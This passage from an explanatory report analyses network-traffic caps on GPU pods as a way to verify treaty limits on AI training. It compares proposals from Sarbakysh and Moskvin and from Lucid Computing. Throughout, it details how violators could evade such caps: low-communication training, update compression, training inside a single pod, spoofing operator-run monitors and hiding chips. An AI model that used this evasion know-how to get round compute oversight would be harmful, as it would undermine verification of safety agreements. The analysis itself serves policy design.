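The inference side of the calculation is now out of date. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a pod of 72 current GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 could handle up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB/s for the pod, or 11 times the 1 Mbit/s cap. An operator could compress the text, but a practical limit for fast pods would probably still have to be higher than the cap.

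### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's July 2026 comparison of traffic between two machines, each with two A100s, was also a small test of such a limit. Their training runs used Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model, and their inference runs used one model each for text, images and short videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 GB/s |
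| Training with DiLoCo | Usually none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |

Video caused less traffic than images because each clip took longer to compute. Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a threshold of 1 MB/s, eight times the 1 Mbit/s in the earlier proposal. Their software also raised an alert if more than 2 GB crossed the link within an hour.

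The DiLoCo run tested whether a violator could stay below the threshold by communicating less. The two machines exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the run, because each traffic spike was at least 150 times the threshold. If the link had been capped at 1 MB/s, sending one 16 GB update would have taken about four and a half hours.

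These results fit the theory, but the test was an easy one. The text model fitted on one machine, so hardly any data had a reason to cross the link. The training run used a basic version of DiLoCo, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not know whether a dangerous run could manage with much less traffic. They also list several differences from real data centers:

- Production systems use dozens of GPUs per instance, and the GPUs have faster links than the A100s in the test.
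- The test left out KV caching and other common ways of making inference more efficient.
- It did not cover research experiments, which take up much of developers' computing power, or other uses of the chips such as weather simulation.
- The monitor took a sample only every 15 seconds and did not cover every network connection.

The most serious weakness is that the monitor was a program on the operator's own machines, so the operator could falsify its readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". They see it as a way for companies to build confidence within one country, and as a starting point for more secure versions. They also mention a 2026 prototype by Amodo that enforces a limit with separate network processors.

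### One rack per pod

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the verification company Lucid Computing, proposes a more detailed design. Each pod is a single rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs and 13.5 TB of fast memory, enough to serve a model with six trillion weights, which is the company's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable. Traffic in each direction could average at most 1 Gbit/s, or 125 MB/s, over any 60 seconds. The company has not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

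The cap is 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) rather than 1 Mbit/s to leave room for the busiest legitimate service. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack could process at most 450,000 input tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s of text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and other overhead. If users sent many images, the traffic could reach 30 to 60 MB/s, which is at most about half the cap.

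The cap can be high because the design is meant only to prevent the training of models much larger than those the pods serve. Training takes more memory than inference. At eight bytes per weight, a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of the served model, would need 480 TB. One copy would fill 36 racks, which would have to send token vectors across the 35 boundaries between them in both directions.

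Without a cap, each rack would contribute 12,000 tokens per second to the training run. A vector of 16,384 values takes up 32,768 bytes, so the cap alone would slow training by a factor of

12,000 × 2 × 35 × 32,768 bytes / 125 MB/s ≈ 220

The design adds a router that sends every request to a randomly chosen pod. Pods could not contact each other directly, which would make it much harder to train a model across them. Lucid Computing estimates that the router would slow such training by a factor of at least 350, even if the violator compresses the vectors and uses additional memory. Its central estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000. At a slowdown of 370, a training run of about 10^27 FLOP on 10,000 racks would take four years instead of four days.

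An AI system produced these estimates, which Lucid Computing attributes to a "Claude/Fable Deep Research analysis". No one has checked them against a real system. The estimates also depend on auditors deciding which pods belong to which router and changing the assignment regularly. Without this safeguard, the lowest estimate falls to a factor of 25.

The router would make inference less efficient for legitimate users. With at least 100 pods behind each router, a follow-up question would have at most a 1% chance of reaching the pod that holds the conversation's KV cache. Without the cache, coding agents could need about 20 times as much prefill. Pods also could not run web searches or code, so an agent's software would do this outside the pod and send each result back as a new request, again to a random pod. Lucid Computing acknowledges that random routing may reduce performance and that the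 effect needs more research.

### Loading the weights

A pod cannot start work until it has the model, and a strict cap makes that very slow. For the 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B, the loading times would be:

| Cap | Data per second | Time to load the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s, Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development | 125 KB | 75 days |
| 1 MB/s, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB | 9.4 days |
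| 1 Gbit/s, Lucid Computing | 125 MB | 1.8 hours |
| 1 GB/s, US export proposal | 1 GB | 13.5 minutes |

The proposal for 1 Mbit/s solves this with the two-way switch, which could, for example, allow full speed once every 48 hours. A violator might also exchange training updates at those times, but the copies of the model would probably have drifted too far apart for their average to be useful. At Meta's pace, a pod would complete about 28,000 training steps in 48 hours, compared with at most 500 between exchanges in the DiLoCo experiments. A service that changes models once a month could also use full speed far less often.

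Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a stricter procedure. The operator would load the weights onto a server that the inspectors trust, and the inspectors would confirm that the transfer is legitimate before the weights go to the pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point out that loading weights moves data in only one direction, whereas copies of a model in training must both send and receive updates.

### Images and video

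The measured peak of 700 KB/s for images was below the 1 MB/s threshold, but it came from a machine with only two GPUs. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, a pod with 128 of them would send about 45 MB/s. That is more than three times the 13.1 MB/s that the 1 Mbit/s proposal assumes for low-communication training, so no single cap could allow all of the image traffic and still rule out the training. Smaller image files would reduce the traffic, though faster GPUs would add to it by producing more images.

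*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests restricting most pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Inspectors could also set separate speed limits for data entering and leaving a pod. A pod could then receive photos and documents at a higher speed but send only text, which would be enough for a chatbot that describes images. A service that generates images would need one of the more closely supervised pods.

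### Reinforcement learning

Pods could generate rollouts for reinforcement learning without exceeding a cap, because this is ordinary inference and the results are text. The same is true of synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. As training relies more on such inference, a cap controls less of the training process.

A cap can still slow the delivery of new weights to the pods. At 1 Mbit/s, the 62 GB of weights in INTELLECT-2 would take almost six days to arrive instead of 14 minutes. In that time, the central group could have completed about 375 more steps, far beyond the four-step delay that worked in the preliminary test. At 1 Gbit/s, the weights would arrive in about eight minutes, faster than in the actual run. Lucid Computing's cap would therefore do little to hinder reinforcement learning on a model of that size, although the random router might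 cause other difficulties.

Developers can also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the updates are much smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name LoRA and reinforcement learning as cases in which interconnect limits may fail, and leave a full analysis to future work.

### Training inside one pod

No cap on outside traffic can prevent training that fits inside a pod. How much a violator could train this way depends on the pod's size and speed. The figures below use the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume for H100s and the speed that Lucid Computing assumes for its rack:

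| Pod | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 128 H100s | 9 days | 91 days | 2.5 years |
| 72 GB200s | 4 days | 40 days | 1.1 years |

The draft treaty limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which one GB200 rack could exceed in four days. If a treaty instead set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same rack would need 11 years to reach it.

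Smaller pods would limit how much hidden training each pod could do. Eight H200s are enough to serve DeepSeek-V3 and would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But small pods make some models more expensive to serve and cannot hold the largest ones. Inspectors would also have to secure nine times as many eight-GPU pods as 72-GPU racks for the same number of chips. If a treaty set a low limit on training compute, it would need other checks on what happens inside each pod, such as repeating a sample of the declared work.

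Lucid Computing's estimates exclude models that can be trained within one pod. At eight bytes per weight, a rack with 13.5 TB of memory could hold everything needed to train a model with about 1.7 trillion weights. Several pods could also each train a full copy of such a model and only rarely combine their updates. In the Llama example, low-communication training with 4-bit updates would need about 66 MB/s per group, roughly half of Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gbit/s. Nobody has shown that this works for a model of Llama's size, and the random router would make it harder. Even so, the cap protects much less against models of this size than the 350-fold estimate suggests.

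### Better training methods

The case for a cap weakens as training methods need less communication. The 1 Mbit/s proposal already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction, and research since then has made that allowance look less generous. Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet, compressed its updates about 73-fold compared with 16-bit values. If a developer could combine this with 500 inner steps for a model like Llama, each pod would need

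131 GB/s / (73 × 500) ≈ 3.6 MB/s

The 1 Mbit/s cap would then slow training by a factor of about 29 instead of 100. This estimate is rough because Covenant-72B was trained with only 30 inner steps between exchanges, and stronger compression may not work as well when the copies train separately for longer.

A factor of 29 would still lengthen Meta's 64 days to about five years. Inspectors could also lower the cap if operators compressed their text, since at one bit per token inference would need 5 KB/s instead of 85 KB/s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that better training methods are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and tokens completely, but that inspectors would probably have to adjust the limits over time. O'Gara and colleagues are more worried, and expect decentralized training to become a larger problem for limits on cluster size.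 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that rapid progress in distributed training makes the long-term usefulness of such limits "increasingly questionable".

More efficient algorithms cause a separate problem. If a developer needs a tenth as much computation, a pod that would have taken ten years to train a dangerous model can do it in one, whatever the cap. Inspectors could respond with smaller pods, but a pod still has to be large enough to serve the permitted models.

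### The conflict with separate prefill

Interconnect limits also hinder the legitimate practice of running prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. In the example from *Prefill-as-a-Service*, a prefill cluster of 512 H200s running Ring-2.5-1T has to send about 170 Gbit/s of cache.

In pods of 72 chips, the 512 H200s would form about seven pods. Under Lucid Computing's cap, they could send a total of

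512 / 72 × 1 Gbit/s ≈ 7 Gbit/s

This is a twenty-fourth of what the cluster needs. MiniMax-M2.5 needs 3.8 Tbit/s, more than 500 times what the cap would allow. Under the 1 Mbit/s proposal, four pods of 128 chips would have 4 Mbit/s in total.

Smaller caches narrow the gap. Luo and colleagues describe a method that stores each cache value in 2 bits, which they say could be combined with their own approach of sending only selected parts of the cache. If the Ring-2.5-1T figure assumes 16 bits per value, 2-bit values would reduce the requirement to about 21 Gbit/s, still three times the cap. The main cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes only 890 bytes per token, so one pod could send the cache for about 140,000 tokens per second at 1 Gbit/s. That might be enough for many services, but a busy pod could exceed it.

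The simplest solution is to put both phases in the same pod. The 56-GPU system that served DeepSeek-V4-Pro with separate prefill and decode groups fitted into one 72-GPU rack, so its caches would not have to cross the capped link. The operator could no longer place the phases in different buildings, an arrangement that improved throughput by about 15% at equal cost in Moonshot's case study. An operator who uses one type of chip for prefill and another for decode would also have to put both types in every pod.

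### Securing and supplementing the cap

A cap works only if the pod has no other connection to the outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cameras, surprise inspections and checks on the supply of network equipment. It also suggests enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals. Lucid Computing wants inspectors to open the machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts.

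Inspectors could also record the traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) describes devices that copy the data on a link or store a fingerprint of it. Inspectors can then compare these records with the operator's declared work, for example by rerunning some of the requests. Cankaya estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to record random samples.

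Inspectors can learn more from taps than from a cap, such as whether a pod runs the model that the operator declared. But to check this, they have to repeat the pod's work in the jointly trusted data center, which does not exist yet. Lucid Computing therefore presents its cap as a first phase that countries could introduce sooner. The two methods also complement each other, since a cap limits how much data the taps have to record. At 1 Mbit/s, a pod can send at most 10.8 GB a day, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

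Limits in network equipment are easy to change. Countries could relax them if large training runs became safe, but a government that left the treaty could also quickly reconnect its pods into a working training cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this a drawback for an agreement that has to last decades. Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove, though the paper expects that they too would have trouble withstanding years of open violation.

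### Undeclared chips and permitted inference

Inspectors can install a cap only on chips they know about. If a country hides 10,000 accelerators, the limits at its registered sites don't slow them, so interconnect limits depend on tracking chips from the factory. MIRI's changes to its draft treaty address this separate problem of training on many small, unregistered groups of chips.

A cap also doesn't limit how much inference a country does. Meta's 16,384 H100s, divided into 128 pods, could process about 5 million input tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B while each pod's traffic stayed below 1 Mbit/s. A country with twice as many pods could process twice as much text, and the traffic would not show whether the pods were being used to serve customers, plan cyberattacks or run a forbidden model.
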